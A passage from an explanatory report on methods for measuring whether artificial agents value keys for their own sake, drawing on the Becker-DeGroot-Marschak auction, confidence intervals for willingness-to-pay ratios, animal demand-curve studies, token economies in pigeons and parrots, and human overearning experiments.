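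A maze agent normally can't tell us the most it would give up for a key. A person or a language model can, and asking is quicker than estimating the number from choices, but they lose nothing by misstating it. Someone who wants to seem keen on keys can say 20 points, and someone who expects to haggle can say 1.

The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964, gives the agent a reason to bid truthfully. The agent states a bid, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the agent gets the key and pays the price, not its bid. If the bid is lower, the agent gets nothing and pays nothing.

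Suppose an agent values a key at 3 points. If it bids 5 and the price is 4, it pays 4 points for something worth 3. If it bids 2 and the price is 2.5, it misses a gain of half a point. Bidding 3 avoids both mistakes, because the agent then buys the key at every price below 3 and at none above it. A lower bid can't reduce what the agent pays, since the bid affects only whether it buys the key.

The reward for truthfulness is weak when the value is small. If prices are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range *W* points wide, an agent that bids *x* instead of its true value *v* loses, on average,

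(*x* − *v*)²/(2*W*),

provided that both numbers lie within the range. An agent that values a surplus key at half a point and bids zero loses only 0.0125 points if prices run from 0 to 10. Narrowing the range to between 0 and 1 raises the loss to 0.125. An experimenter looking for weak intrinsic values should therefore draw prices from a narrow range. The range should also include some negative prices, which are bonuses for taking the key, so that an agent that dislikes keys can bid below zero.

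The procedure also assumes that the agent understands the rule, believes that its bid doesn't influence the price, knows what the key is worth to it and chooses bids that serve its own valuations. The proof that truthful bidding is best no longer holds if the agent is unsure what the key is worth to it. A program trained by reinforcement learning would have to learn to bid, and training it on the points it earned from bidding on surplus keys would lead it to bid zero. The experimenter could train it to bid on coins and then offer it a key. Even then, an agent whose attachment to keys is just a habit of walking towards them might bid nothing and still take detours that lose it points to fetch them.

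In a variant without bids, the agent says yes or no to each price on a fixed list. The experimenter then carries out the agent's answer to one price chosen at random, so any answer might count. This variant suits an agent that can only accept or refuse.

Researchers sometimes run the bidding procedure without real payments. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people chatted with four language models and then bid hypothetical amounts, from $0 to $10 a week, for a subscription to each. They first had to pass comprehension checks. On average, they bid 43 cents more for a model fine-tuned to their own preferences than for the generic version. In 72.3% of cases, the model with the highest bid also had the highest rating. The bids were therefore not arbitrary, but this agreement doesn't show that anyone would have paid the extra 43 cents.

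### Confidence intervals for a ratio

An estimated price needs an interval around it, because another set of offers would have given a slightly different answer. Statisticians have well-established standard errors for the intercept and the slope, but a ratio of two uncertain numbers is harder to handle. Let *a* be the estimated intercept and *b* the estimated slope, so that the price is −*a*/*b*. The most common approach, the delta method, treats the ratio as roughly a straight-line function of *a* and *b* near the estimate. It gives a standard error of

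*t* × √(var(*a*) + 2*v* cov(*a*, *b*) + *v*² var(*b*)),

where var and cov are the estimated variances and covariance, and *v* and *t* take their estimated values. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is always symmetric and finite.

The Fieller method starts from the fact that the log-odds are zero at the true price. The experimenter takes a candidate price *p* and calculates

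(*a* + *bp*) / √(var(*a*) + 2*p* cov(*a*, *b*) + *p*² var(*b*)).

If the result lies between −1.96 and 1.96, the data are compatible with that price. The interval consists of all compatible prices, and its ends are the solutions of a quadratic equation. It can be asymmetric, and Gatta and colleagues show that it becomes unbounded when the slope is not significantly different from zero.

The table compares both intervals for the noisier agent, with *v* = 1 and *t* = 2. It assumes that equal numbers of offers require the agent to give up 0, 1, 2 and 3 points, and that the estimates equal the true values.

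| Total offers | Delta method | Fieller method |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.39 to 2.39 points | any price at all |
| 80 | 0.02 to 1.98 points | −2.12 to 2.06 points |
| 200 | 0.38 to 1.62 points | 0.08 to 1.58 points |

With 80 offers, an experimenter using the delta method would conclude that the agent places a positive value on the key, but the Fieller interval includes zero and a wide range of negative values. The intercept also shows that the delta method is overconfident here. A value of zero means an intercept of zero, and the intercept is only 1.3 standard errors above zero. An experimenter who only wants to know whether *v* is positive should test the intercept, without estimating a ratio.

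With less noise, the choice of method hardly matters. For the steadier agent, 200 offers give an interval of 0.80 to 1.20 by the delta method and 0.79 to 1.20 by Fieller's. This agrees with the simulations in *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay* (Hole, 2007), where four methods mostly gave accurate and similar results, and the delta method did best on well-behaved data. *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay* (Carson and Czajkowski, 2019) is more critical of the delta method. It points out that most such simulations, including Hole's, assumed a cost slope far from zero, where the method works well. It cites an old rule that the slope should be at least 8.75 standard errors from zero. That looks stricter than necessary for the steadier agent, whose slope is about 7.5 standard errors from zero, but the noisier agent's slope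 is only 3.7 standard errors from zero even after 200 offers.

The Krinsky-Robb method gets an interval by simulation instead. It draws many pairs of intercepts and slopes from their estimated joint distribution, calculates the price for each pair and reports the middle 95%. The experimenter should report the median and percentiles of these prices. Their average and standard deviation are useless because a few draws have slopes almost equal to zero and produce enormous ratios. In an example from Carson and Czajkowski, where the slope is only just significant, the standard deviation of the simulated prices was 0.82 after 100 draws and about 12,770 after 100 million. The median was 0.84 after 100 draws and 0.97 from 1,000 draws onwards.

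Bootstrapping, which resamples the agent's actual choices, doesn't assume that the estimates are normally distributed. Hole found it more robust when the data were noisy or the model was wrong. But an ordinary bootstrap always gives a finite interval, even when the data can't rule out any price.

### When cost hardly affects the choices

A slope near zero means that the agent takes the key about as often at high costs as at low ones. The ratio's denominator is then close to zero. Suppose an agent takes 60% of the keys at every cost, so the intercept is about 0.4 and the true slope is zero. If chance makes the estimated slope −0.01, the estimated price is about 40 points. If chance makes it +0.01, the estimated price is about −40 points. Neither estimate describes the agent, so the experimenter should report that the agent took 60% of the keys regardless of cost and that these choices don't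 determine a price.

Such failures occur in practice. Reusens and colleagues found that a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, always chose the first hotel room, whatever it cost. The choices of a larger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, initially implied a sensible price of HK$849 a night for access to the hotel club. When the prompt said that the user's employer was paying for everything and wanted the user to be comfortable, the estimate rose to HK$92,562, although no room in the experiment cost more than HK$3,200. That figure is an extrapolation, and a very weak response to cost could have produced it. After the researchers added three examples of the user choosing the dearer room, the model's price coefficient became positive, meaning that it favoured higher prices. Reusens and colleagues suggest that it had come to treat a high price as a sign of comfort. Similarly, a maze agent might be drawn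 to the floor colour that marks a key requiring a large sacrifice of end-goal performance.

Carson and Czajkowski propose writing the cost coefficient as an exponential, which forces the estimated slope to be negative. This makes the interval for the price finite and, with small samples, often much narrower. Estimates can still be absurdly high, because the slope can be very close to zero. The restriction is reasonable for human shoppers, who seldom want to pay more for the same thing. In a test with keys, however, it assumes that the agent dislikes losing points, which the experimenter may still have to establish. The check with two identical chests, only one of which carries a cost, should therefore come first.

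### Agents that always or never pay

Some agents respond clearly to the number of points they must give up, but their choices still don't allow a precise price estimate. Suppose an agent takes every key when it must give up 0 or 1 points and refuses every key at 2 or 3. A steeper slope always fits these choices slightly better, so the regression's slope estimate never converges. The data show only that the accepted price lies between 1 and 2 points and that the noise is small compared with the spacing of the prices tested. Offers at 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75 points would narrow the range.

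An agent that takes the key at every cost up to 3 points has an accepted price of at least 3, and its choices set no upper limit. The experimenter needs only a few offers to establish this lower bound. If the agent's true acceptance rate at 3 points were one half or less, it would accept all five of five offers at most about 3% of the time. An agent that refuses at every cost, including zero, has an accepted price of at most zero, and the experimenter can find out how far below zero it is only by offering bonuses for taking the key.

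Reusens and colleagues met the same problem when they told Gemini-3.1-Pro that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible. It always chose the cheaper room, so they could not estimate a price for any of the extras in the better rooms. The smallest difference between two room prices was HK$400, so the model's choices showed only that it valued the extras at less than that. They could have been worth HK$300 or nothing.

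Replacing a bound with a single number can mislead. If an experimenter tests ten agents and five accept every cost up to 3 points, recording those five as 3 will make the average too low. Leaving them out will usually make it lower still. The median is safer as long as most agents have a price within the range of costs tested.

### Comparing reward functions

An experimenter can also look for intrinsic value without first estimating a price, by testing whether a reward for keys helps predict the agent's choices. The experimenter fits two reward functions to the same choices, one that counts only chest points and costs and one that also adds *w* points for each key, and compares their log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a fitted model gave to the agent's actual choices, so a higher value means better predictions.

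Adding a term can never make the best fit worse, so only a large enough improvement counts as evidence for the term. For surplus keys, the comparison is between the logit model fitted with *v* fixed at zero and the same model fitted with *v* free. If keys have no intrinsic value, twice the gain in log-likelihood will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time in large samples. Over 200 offers with the acceptance rates in the first table, twice the gain is about 45 for the steadier agent and 4.3 for the noisier one. Both agents value the key at 1 point, but the evidence that they value it at all is overwhelming for the steadier agent and marginal for the noisier one.

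The noise scale has to be estimated in both fits. Without a term for keys, the best-fitting noise scale for the steadier agent rises from 0.5 to about 1.1, because the model can only account for the agent's preference for keys as noise. The simpler model also predicts that an agent will take a free surplus key exactly half the time, so a general habit of picking things up would contradict it even if the agent had no particular preference for keys. A fairer comparison gives both reward functions a constant for taking any object, estimated partly from sham items, and adds the term for keys to only one of them.

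The same test works for whole routes through a maze. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a reward function by how well it predicts an agent's actions. For each level of noise, a program works backwards from the last step to calculate how likely an agent pursuing that reward would be to take each action. It then keeps the noise level that best predicts the real agent and subtracts the score for random guessing. In the paper's example, a mouse that moves towards cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, compared with 0.69 for a mouse that always does so. Scoring reward functions with and without a term for keys would automatically account for use value, since the calculation includes every chest that a key might later open.

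The estimate works only if the mazes separate keys from chests. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when an agent's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the agent appears at least as directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. Suppose a program only fetches keys, and a machine then uses them to open chests. A reward defined on keys will predict the program's behaviour at least as well as any reward defined on chests, even if its goal is only to open chests. Providing more keys than the chests require separates the two, because the surplus keys open no chests.

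A flexible reward function can also fit a goal that the agent was never trained to pursue. MacDermott and colleagues tested their method on a small grid with a cliff, and made the task easier by enlarging the area that counted as the goal. The best agent walked to the nearest part of that area. When the researchers used a neural network to find the reward function that best predicted this route, the result was a narrower goal, consisting of only those nearest squares. Similarly, in a test with keys, an agent that passes many keys on its best route could look as if it valued them. Restricting the extra term to a single number, *w*, limits this kind of overfitting but doesn't remove it.

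MacDermott and colleagues also warn that two nearly identical agents can get very different scores if one early action takes them into different parts of an environment. An experimenter can estimate *w* in one set of mazes and use it to predict choices in another, where the keys lie in different places and collecting them reduces end-goal performance by different amounts. The term for keys should improve those predictions too if it reflects a stable valuation, but the improvement will probably disappear if the term only describes the routes in the original mazes.

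## Demand curves in animals, and what animals and people pay for a means

A logit model estimates a price from single offers that an agent accepts or rejects. Animal researchers more often let the animal take as much as it will work for and record the amount. In a consumer demand test, an animal works for a good such as food, and the price is the work required for each unit, for example ten lever presses per pellet. The researchers raise the price in steps and plot the amount the animal takes against the price, which gives a demand curve. The curve measures well how strongly an animal pursues something, but it reveals little about whether the animal wants that thing for its own sake.

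### Elasticity, peak spending and breakpoints

When the price of a good rises, an animal has to work harder to get the same amount, and it may consume less. Elasticity is the percentage change in consumption for each 1% change in price. If a 10% price rise reduces consumption by 20%, the elasticity is −2. On a graph with logarithmic axes, elasticity is the slope of the demand curve. Newman and Ferrario (2020), in *An improved demand curve for analysis of food or drug consumption*, give two human examples. The elasticity is about −3.8 for soft drinks, which people readily give up when the price rises, and about −0.4 for cigarettes, which they mostly keep buying.

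The animal's total work is the price multiplied by the amount it takes. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1. In that range, consumption falls proportionally less than the price rises, so total work increases. When the elasticity is below −1, demand is elastic and total work falls as the price rises. Total work therefore peaks at the price where the elasticity is −1, which researchers call *P*max.

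Welfare researchers treat goods with inelastic demand as necessities and goods with elastic demand as luxuries. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes an experiment by Sherwin in which mice pressed a switch to reach a running wheel or a system of tunnels. As the number of presses required went up, the mice visited the tunnels less often but visited the wheel as often as before.

Measuring a whole curve can take weeks. A progressive-ratio schedule is quicker because it raises the requirement within a single session, after every reward or every few rewards. The animal's breakpoint is the last requirement it completes before giving up.

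### The exponential demand equation

Many researchers who study animals working for food or drugs fit an equation that Hursh and Silberberg proposed in 2008:

log *Q* = log *Q*₀ + *k*(e^(−*αQ*₀*C*) − 1).

Here *Q* is the amount the animal takes, *C* is the price and *Q*₀ is the amount it would take if the good were almost free. The constant *k* sets the range of the curve, because at very high prices log *Q* levels off at *k* below log *Q*₀. For a given *k*, a smaller *α* means the animal tolerates higher prices. Multiplying the price by *Q*₀ makes *α* comparable between goods with different units or strengths.

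Newman and Ferrario fitted this equation, with natural logarithms, to one rat's cocaine consumption. With *k* set to 4, they estimated *Q*₀ at 0.4 milligrams and *α* at 0.00948. At a price of 50 presses per milligram, *αQ*₀*C* is 0.19, e^(−0.19) is 0.83, and the last term of the equation is −0.69. The rat should therefore take e^(−0.69), or half, of the amount it would take if cocaine were free. The same calculation at other prices gives the following curve.

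| Price (presses per mg) | Amount taken (mg) | Total presses | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.345 | 3.4 | −0.15 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 10.0 | −0.63 |
| 94 | 0.120 | 11.3 | −1.00 |
| 200 | 0.048 | 9.5 | −1.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 8.0 | −0.34 |

The elasticity is −*kx*e^(−*x*), where *x* is *αQ*₀*C*. When *k* is 4, it first reaches −1 at *x* = 0.357. Dividing 0.357 by *αQ*₀ gives a *P*max of 94 presses per milligram.

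"Essential value" is a single number for comparing how strongly animals defend their consumption of different goods. Lambert, Osina and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating contributions of progressive ratio analysis to economic metrics of demand*, define it as *Q*₀ × *P*max. For this rat it is about 38 presses, the number it would need to make at *P*max to get the whole amount it takes when the good is free. Giannotti, Mottarlini and colleagues (2022), in *Oxytocin and orexin systems bidirectionally regulate the ability of opioid cues*, use 1/(100*αk*^1.5) instead. Both values rise as *α* falls, but their scales differ, so readers can't compare essential values across the two definitions.

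One of Newman and Ferrario's two main criticisms of the equation is that the consumption it predicts never falls to zero. For this rat, predicted consumption levels off at about 0.007 milligrams, so at a million presses per milligram the equation predicts more than 7,000 presses from an animal whose output supposedly peaked at 11. Even at 1,000 presses per milligram, the elasticity has already moved back towards zero, as if the rat had become less sensitive to price.

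The other criticism is that researchers usually choose *k* instead of estimating it. One common rule sets *k* to the widest range of log consumption in any session of the study, so the result for one animal can depend on which other animals took part. Newman and Ferrario fitted the same rat's data with four values of *k*.

| *k* | *Q*₀ (mg) | *α* | *P*max | *Q*₀ × *P*max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.319 | 0.0149 | 130 | 41.5 |
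| 4 | 0.400 | 0.0095 | 94 | 37.7 |
| 5 | 0.420 | 0.0064 | 97 | 40.7 |
| 6 | 0.390 | 0.0047 | 112 | 43.6 |

The rat's behaviour is the same in every row, but *α* falls by more than two thirds. *Q*₀ × *P*max varies by only 16%. The result of the formula that Giannotti and colleagues use would vary by about 12%, because its factor *k*^1.5 offsets most of the change in *α*.

Newman and Ferrario propose a different curve, which is flat at low prices, bends, and then falls towards zero. All of its parameters come from the data, but fitting it still requires a suitable range of prices. In 90 sessions with nine rats, one session had no price at which the elasticity was −1, and three gave extreme values of *Q*₀ × *P*max. In one of those three, the prices tested apparently did not cover the bend.

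### A demand test in a home cage

Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, tested 12 female mice that lived together. A gate let one mouse at a time into a test cage, where sensors identified it by a chip under its skin. In the "working corner", a mouse had to poke its nose at a sensor a set number of times to get ten seconds of drinking. This number was one on the first day and rose by one each day. In a neighbouring corner, a second liquid always required one nosepoke. A mouse dropped out of a run after two days in a row without completing the required nosepokes in the working corner.

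The experiment had eight runs, each with a different pair of liquids. In some, the mice worked for a pleasant drink while water was easy to get. In others, they worked for water while a bitter, sour or salty drink was easy to get. In a control run, both corners supplied water.

| Drink the mice worked for | Cheap alternative | Highest price any mouse paid | Slope of demand curve |
|---|---|---|---|
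| Water | Bitter (quinine) | 64, when the run was halted | −0.23 |
| Water | Sour (hydrochloric acid) | 22 | −1.35 |
| Apple juice | Water | 22 | −1.52 |
| Almond milk | Water | 18 | −1.62 |
| Stronger sugar solution | Water | 13 | −1.29 |
| Weaker sugar solution | Water | 8 | −1.09 |
| Water | Salty | 7 | −1.75 |
| Water | Water | 7 | −0.79 |

Ten of the 12 mice were still nosepoking for the water when Kahnau and colleagues stopped the quinine run after 64 days, so 64 nosepokes is a lower bound on how many they would make. The same mice would make no more than seven for the same water when the alternative was also water. How much an animal will do for a good therefore depends on the best alternative, just as the use value of a key depends on how well the agent could do without it.

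In the control run, mice also worked for no apparent gain, making up to seven nosepokes for water they could get with one nosepoke in the next corner. Researchers call this contrafreeloading. Kahnau and colleagues suggest that laboratory mice do it because they have little else to do, and propose seven nosepokes as a baseline. Against that baseline, there is no sign that the mice minded the salty drink. A sham item provides the same kind of baseline in a key test.

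Ranking the drinks by slope gives a different order from ranking them by the highest number of nosepokes per drink. The apple juice curve is steep largely because the mice drank so much juice when each drink took one nosepoke. At that level, the fitted lines imply about 117 drinks of juice a day per mouse, compared with 15 drinks from the working corner in the control run. At seven nosepokes, the mice still took about six drinks of juice a day, compared with three of water. Judged by slope alone, however, they cared less about juice than about water that they could also get nearby with little work.

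Every mouse met the drinks in the same order and the number of nosepokes required only ever rose, so the effects of the requirement are hard to separate from those of time. The mice were also ageing, and only seven remained by the last two runs. Kahnau and colleagues then offered water against quinine again, and all seven mice kept working as the requirement rose to eight nosepokes, when the researchers ended the test. This shows that the mice could still do the task, but not that they would still have made 64 nosepokes. Visits to the working corner also took longer at higher requirements, lasting about 16 seconds at one nosepoke and about 64 seconds at 64.

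### Breakpoints and demand curves measure different things

Researchers could skip the demand curve if breakpoints measured the same thing as *P*max. Lambert and colleagues compared the two measures in 96 adults with disabilities, nearly all of whom rolled a die to earn small snacks or short stretches of music. In the progressive-ratio sessions, the requirement rose by three rolls after every second reward (1, 1, 4, 4, 7, 7 and so on). To measure a demand curve, they kept the requirement fixed throughout each session and raised it by three rolls for the next one.

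The breakpoint had almost no correlation with *P*max (*r* = 0.09), but it did predict how many rewards people took at one roll each (*r* = 0.82) and how many rolls they made at *P*max (*r* = 0.75). When Lambert and colleagues estimated *P*max from the progressive-ratio sessions, the estimate matched the value from the demand curve for only 8 people and was too high for 64. People with the same *P*max could also work very different amounts. Two participants both had a *P*max of four rolls per reward, but one made more than 400 rolls in that session and the other fewer than 30.

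These results are tentative, because the progressive-ratio test always came first and participants also earned gift cards for their time. Still, there is good reason to expect the two measures to differ. In a progressive-ratio session, people reach the high work requirements only after receiving all the rewards that took less work, so those who are soon satisfied stop early.

The same thing could happen in a key test. Suppose an agent must give up half a point for the first key, 1 point for the second, 1.5 for the third, and so on. An agent that values one key at 5 points and doesn't want a second will stop after giving up half a point. An agent that values every key at 2 points will continue until the next key requires 2 points. The second agent has the higher breakpoint, although the first would have given up more for its one key.

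### Derived demand

Economists call the demand for a means derived demand, because it depends on the demand for what the means can obtain. Pigeons can learn to work for tokens, such as coloured squares on a touchscreen, that they later exchange for food or water. Tan and Hackenberg (2015), in *Pigeons' demand and preference for specific and generalized conditioned reinforcers*, describe an earlier experiment by DeFulio and colleagues in which hungry pigeons earned mainly food tokens and thirsty ones earned mainly water tokens. When the tokens could be exchanged for either, the birds nearly always chose whichever they had been deprived of.

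Tan and Hackenberg measured full demand curves for three types of token with six pigeons, requiring from 1 to 1,500 pecks per token. The exponential demand equation accounted for over 90% of the variation in the birds' responses. Demand was strongest for food tokens, then for tokens that bought either food or water, then for water tokens. The tokens themselves could not feed the birds, but their demand curves look much like those for food. The curves alone do not show whether the pigeons wanted the tokens as a means or as an end.

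A little algebra shows why. Suppose a token costs *C* pecks to earn and *X* pecks to exchange, and buys one portion of food. A pigeon that cares only about food faces a total price of *C* + *X* per portion. If it would buy *F*(*p*) portions at a total price of *p*, its demand for tokens is

*F*(*C* + *X*).

If a pigeon must make *C* pecks to earn a token and *X* pecks to exchange it for food, the elasticity of its demand for tokens is the elasticity of its demand for food at *C* + *X* pecks, multiplied by *C*/(*C* + *X*). When earning and exchanging each take 50 pecks, and the elasticity for food at 100 pecks is −1.2, the elasticity for tokens is −0.6. By the usual rule, the token is a necessity and the food is a luxury, although the pigeon wants the token only for the food.

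If the pigeon also gives each token an intrinsic value worth *w* pecks, its demand becomes *F*(*C* + *X* − *w*). The curve keeps its shape and shifts *w* pecks towards higher peck requirements. An intrinsic value of 10 pecks has exactly the same effect as requiring 10 fewer pecks for the exchange, and slightly greater hunger could look similar.

Bullock and Hackenberg (2006), in *Second-Order Schedules of Token Reinforcement with Pigeons*, varied the work needed to earn tokens and the number of tokens required before an exchange. Varying these separately can test whether birds respond to the total work required for food, but it cannot measure *w*, because in the formula *w* shifts demand by the same amount whichever requirement changes. Measuring *w* also requires a demand curve for food that equally hungry birds earn directly, without tokens.

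Saving up tokens is no better as evidence of intrinsic value. In *Behavioral economic analysis of pigeons' token accumulation and reinforcer demand*, each of six pigeons, once it had a token, could either earn another or work to start exchanging its tokens for food. If earning a token takes 50 pecks and starting an exchange takes 100, a bird needs 150 pecks per portion of food when it exchanges one token at a time, but only 70 when it saves five tokens first. A pigeon that hoards tokens may just be reducing the work needed for each portion.

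### Choosing between a token and what it buys

Another way to test whether an animal values a token intrinsically is to let it choose between the token and the food the token buys. Taking the token means more effort and a longer wait for the same food, so an animal that cares only about food should refuse the token.

Krasheninnikova and colleagues tested four species of parrot in *Economic Decision-Making in Parrots*. When the birds could choose between a walnut and a token they could exchange for one, all the great green and blue-throated macaws reliably took the walnut, but only two blue-headed macaws and two grey parrots did. According to *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, roughly half the grey parrots chose the token when it brought no gain, and the researchers discussed whether those birds had come to prefer the higher-value tokens.

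Given a choice between a sunflower seed and a token for dry corn, a food they valued less, all but one of the birds took the seed. This is evidence against a strong general attachment to tokens, but it doesn't show how much the birds would give up for the walnut token. Walnut was the best food in the experiment, so they never had to give up a better food to get that token. They gave up only a little time and effort, and a weak attachment or a habit of trading would be enough to explain that.

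### Pigeons that lose food by pecking

Other experiments greatly increased what an animal lost by taking an unnecessary action. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes how Brown and Jenkins lit a small disc, called a key, just before giving pigeons grain. The grain arrived whether or not the birds pecked. Within 160 trials, 68 of the 70 pigeons had pecked at the light.

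Williams and Williams (1969) changed the rule so that pecking at the light cancelled the grain, which meant a pigeon could get all the food by not pecking. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, the pigeons never completely stopped pecking, and only one obtained more than 90% of the available food. The paper simulates the birds using a model with two learning systems. With the settings that reproduce the persistent birds, the simulated pigeons lose almost half of the 50 portions available in each session.

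A pigeon may peck without gaining anything it values. On the Pavlovian explanation, the light triggers pecking because it has reliably come before food, whatever happens after the peck. An experimenter who treated pecking as a good would still calculate a very high price for it, about one portion of food, because a pigeon that pecks on half the trials gives up a whole portion on each of those trials.

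A program that has learned to walk towards keys might also keep doing so even when it loses a lot by it. One way to test for this is to change the action that obtains the key, for example by making the agent walk away from the key to step on a switch. If the agent has already learned from other objects how such switches work, and uses them to get surplus keys, a tendency to approach keys can't explain its behaviour.

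### What people pay for a means

People also keep acquiring things they can't use. Hsee, Zhang and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Overearning*, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) gives the details. Participants listened to pleasant piano music and could press a button that interrupted it with the sound of sawing. One group earned a chocolate for every 20 presses, and a second group earned one for every 120. Participants knew from the beginning that they could eat the chocolates afterwards but had to leave any they didn't eat.

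The group with the better rate earned an average of 10.7 chocolates each and ate 4.3. They listened to about 128 bursts of noise to earn the other 6.4, which brought them nothing. The group with the worse rate earned an average of 2.5 chocolates each, which took about 300 presses, compared with 214 in the group with the better rate. Hsee and colleagues conclude that people worked until they felt tired instead of stopping when they had enough.

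The surplus chocolates could reflect an intrinsic value, but people may instead have overestimated their appetite or failed to think about it. A second experiment helps separate these explanations. Participants earned jokes that were all shown on a screen within three minutes, so each extra joke left less time to read the others. The best number averaged 6.6. People earned 11.3 when they started straight away, but only 6.9 when the researchers first asked them to think about how many they wanted, and they were happier at the end. Inattention is a better explanation, because there is no obvious reason why thinking about the number would remove nearly all the excess if people valued the extra jokes for their own sake. An experimenter can use the same check on a language model by asking it to work out how many keys it needs before offering it more.

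Describing something as a means can also make people pay less for it. In *Eyes on the Prize*, Shaddy and Fishbach (2018) reported six experiments on this effect. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Free Shipping*, the researchers told one group of participants that an auction was meant to measure demand for a chef's knife, and that a cutting board was also for sale because a knife needs one. Both items retailed for $39.99. The group bid an average of $17.17 for the knife and $14.43 for the board. Another group, for whom the board was presented as the main item, bid more for the board than for the knife, by a similar margin.

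In one of their experiments, people bid an average of $23.38 for a signed copy of a book by the economist Richard Thaler, but others bid about half as much for a tote bag containing the same book. The difference implies that the bag was worth −$11.20. The effect also appeared in how people spent their time. Chicago Booth Review's *Want to Motivate People?* (2018) reports that participants spent less time on an article when they read it as preparation for another, but divided their time equally when the goal was to understand both.

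People probably didn't think the bag was worth less than nothing, since they could throw it away and keep the book. Shaddy and Fishbach note that participants rarely valued the two options side by side, and that doing so might have changed the result. An experimenter therefore can't find the value of a means by subtracting one group's price for the end from another group's price for the bundle. If a language model responds as these participants did, telling it that a key is only a means could reduce how much it will give up for the key and hide a weak intrinsic value. The experimenter should describe the sham item in the same way as the key and offer both to the same model.

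### What does not carry over to artificial agents

An animal's demand depends on its bodily state. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* describes hens that normally preferred a cage with litter and no food to a wire-floored cage with food. After going without food, they chose the cage with the wire floor. A program in a maze has no hunger unless its designers build in something similar. Its need for keys depends on how many chests remain and how many keys it already holds, and the experimenter can set both numbers exactly.

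*Q*₀ is meaningful for an animal because it stops eating when it is full, but a program that gives every key the same intrinsic value also lacks such a stopping point. If the program chooses consistently, its demand drops abruptly at the accepted price. Choice noise makes the drop gradual, so elasticity then depends on the noise. Both agents in the logit example value a key at 1 point, but at a cost of 1 point, elasticity is −1 for the steadier agent and −0.25 for the noisier one. On the welfare researchers' reading, keys would seem more of a necessity to the noisier agent, although both agents have the same accepted price.

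Fatigue also helps determine an animal's breakpoint. Because a program doesn't tire, extra steps reduce its reward only through the delay they cause, so its step count can't be compared directly with an animal's count of nosepokes.

Finally, animals may be able to get the good outside the session. Researchers call an experiment a closed economy if the animal gets all of its supply during sessions, and an open economy if it can also get some elsewhere. Giannotti and colleagues found that rats had a higher *P*max and a higher essential value for heroin than for food pellets, and concluded that heroin was a necessity and food a luxury under their experimental conditions. But the rats could get heroin only by working for it, while their cages always contained ordinary food. That difference alone could make their demand for pellets more elastic.

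If an artificial agent's keys carry over between episodes, a key that is surplus in one episode may open a chest in a later one. A language model may also collect surplus keys as if the game were going to continue after the last question. The experimenter should clear the inventory after each episode, and the agent must have learned from training or the prompt that its keys will disappear.

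## Separating intrinsic value from usefulness and mistaken beliefs

Emptying an agent's inventory after each episode makes a surplus key useless, but the agent may still expect the key to open something. That mistaken belief and an intrinsic value for keys can lead the agent to sacrifice the same amount of end-goal performance. The two explanations predict different sacrifices when the chests are worth more, so a simple test is to raise the chests' value. Economists have tried several other ways of separating the two in experiments on people who pay to keep control of a decision, and their results also reveal a weakness in this test.

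### Varying the stakes

Let *V* be the stakes, meaning the size of the reward that the key could help to obtain. Let *q* be the amount by which the agent believes the key raises its chance of obtaining that reward. For an agent that neither seeks nor avoids risk,

accepted price = *w* + *qV*,

where *w* is the intrinsic value, as before. The term *qV* contains both the key's true use value and any error in the agent's estimate of it. For a surplus key the true use value is zero, so any positive *q* is a mistake.

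Suppose the only chest is worth 10 points. An agent that knows the key is useless but values it intrinsically at 0.4 points will give up to 0.4 points for it. So will an agent that cares only about chests but wrongly believes the key raises its chance of opening one by four percentage points. Making more offers with the same chest would measure the 0.4 more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two agents. Raising the chest's worth to 50 points would, because the first agent would still give up at most 0.4 points for the key, while the second would give up as many as 2.

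| Agent | Price at *V* = 0 | Price at *V* = 10 | Price at *V* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 0.4, *q* = 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| *w* = 0, *q* = 0.04 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| *w* = 0.2, *q* = 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Plotted against the stakes, each agent's price is a straight line. The slope is *q*, and the height of the line at zero stakes is *w*. If the experimenter measures prices *P*₁ and *P*₂ at stakes *V*₁ and *V*₂, then

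*q* = (*P*₂ − *P*₁)/(*V*₂ − *V*₁) and *w* = *P*₁ − *qV*₁.

For the agent in the last row, *q* is 0.8/40 = 0.02 and *w* is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

The stakes should be far apart. If each measured sacrifice has a standard error of 0.1 points, the standard error of *w* is 0.13 with stakes of 10 and 50, but 0.22 with stakes of 10 and 20. Empty chests are even better, because the sacrifice at zero stakes directly estimates *w*, but the agent then needs something else to lose, such as coins.

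An experimenter can also estimate everything in one logistic regression of the choices on the stakes and the cost. Under the logit model, the logarithm of the odds of taking the key is

*w*/*t* + (*q*/*t*)*V* − *c*/*t*,

so dividing the intercept and the coefficient on *V* by the size of the cost coefficient gives *w* and *q*.

The experimenter should change only the chest's point value between conditions. If the experimenter multiplies the points for chests, coins and deductions by five, an agent that judges each reward relative to the others may treat this as a change of units. It will then give up five times as many points for everything, including a key it values for its own sake.

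An agent that places no intrinsic value on keys can also produce a line that starts above zero. Suppose an agent with a mistaken *q* of 0.04 has seldom met a 50-point chest and reacts to it as if it were worth 30. When the chest's worth rises from 10 points to 50, the amount the agent gives up for a key rises only from 0.4 to 1.2, and the calculation wrongly gives it an intrinsic value of 0.2. The experimenter can check for this with a key that opens a chest, say, one time in five. The line for that key should have a slope of 0.2 and pass close to zero, unless the agent values keys for themselves or misjudges the stakes. Repeating the check with a plain object that works equally often helps to tell which. A belief that the key has some other use, such as opening doors, would also raise the line, because the value of that use doesn't depend on what the chests are worth.

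### What people pay to keep control of a decision

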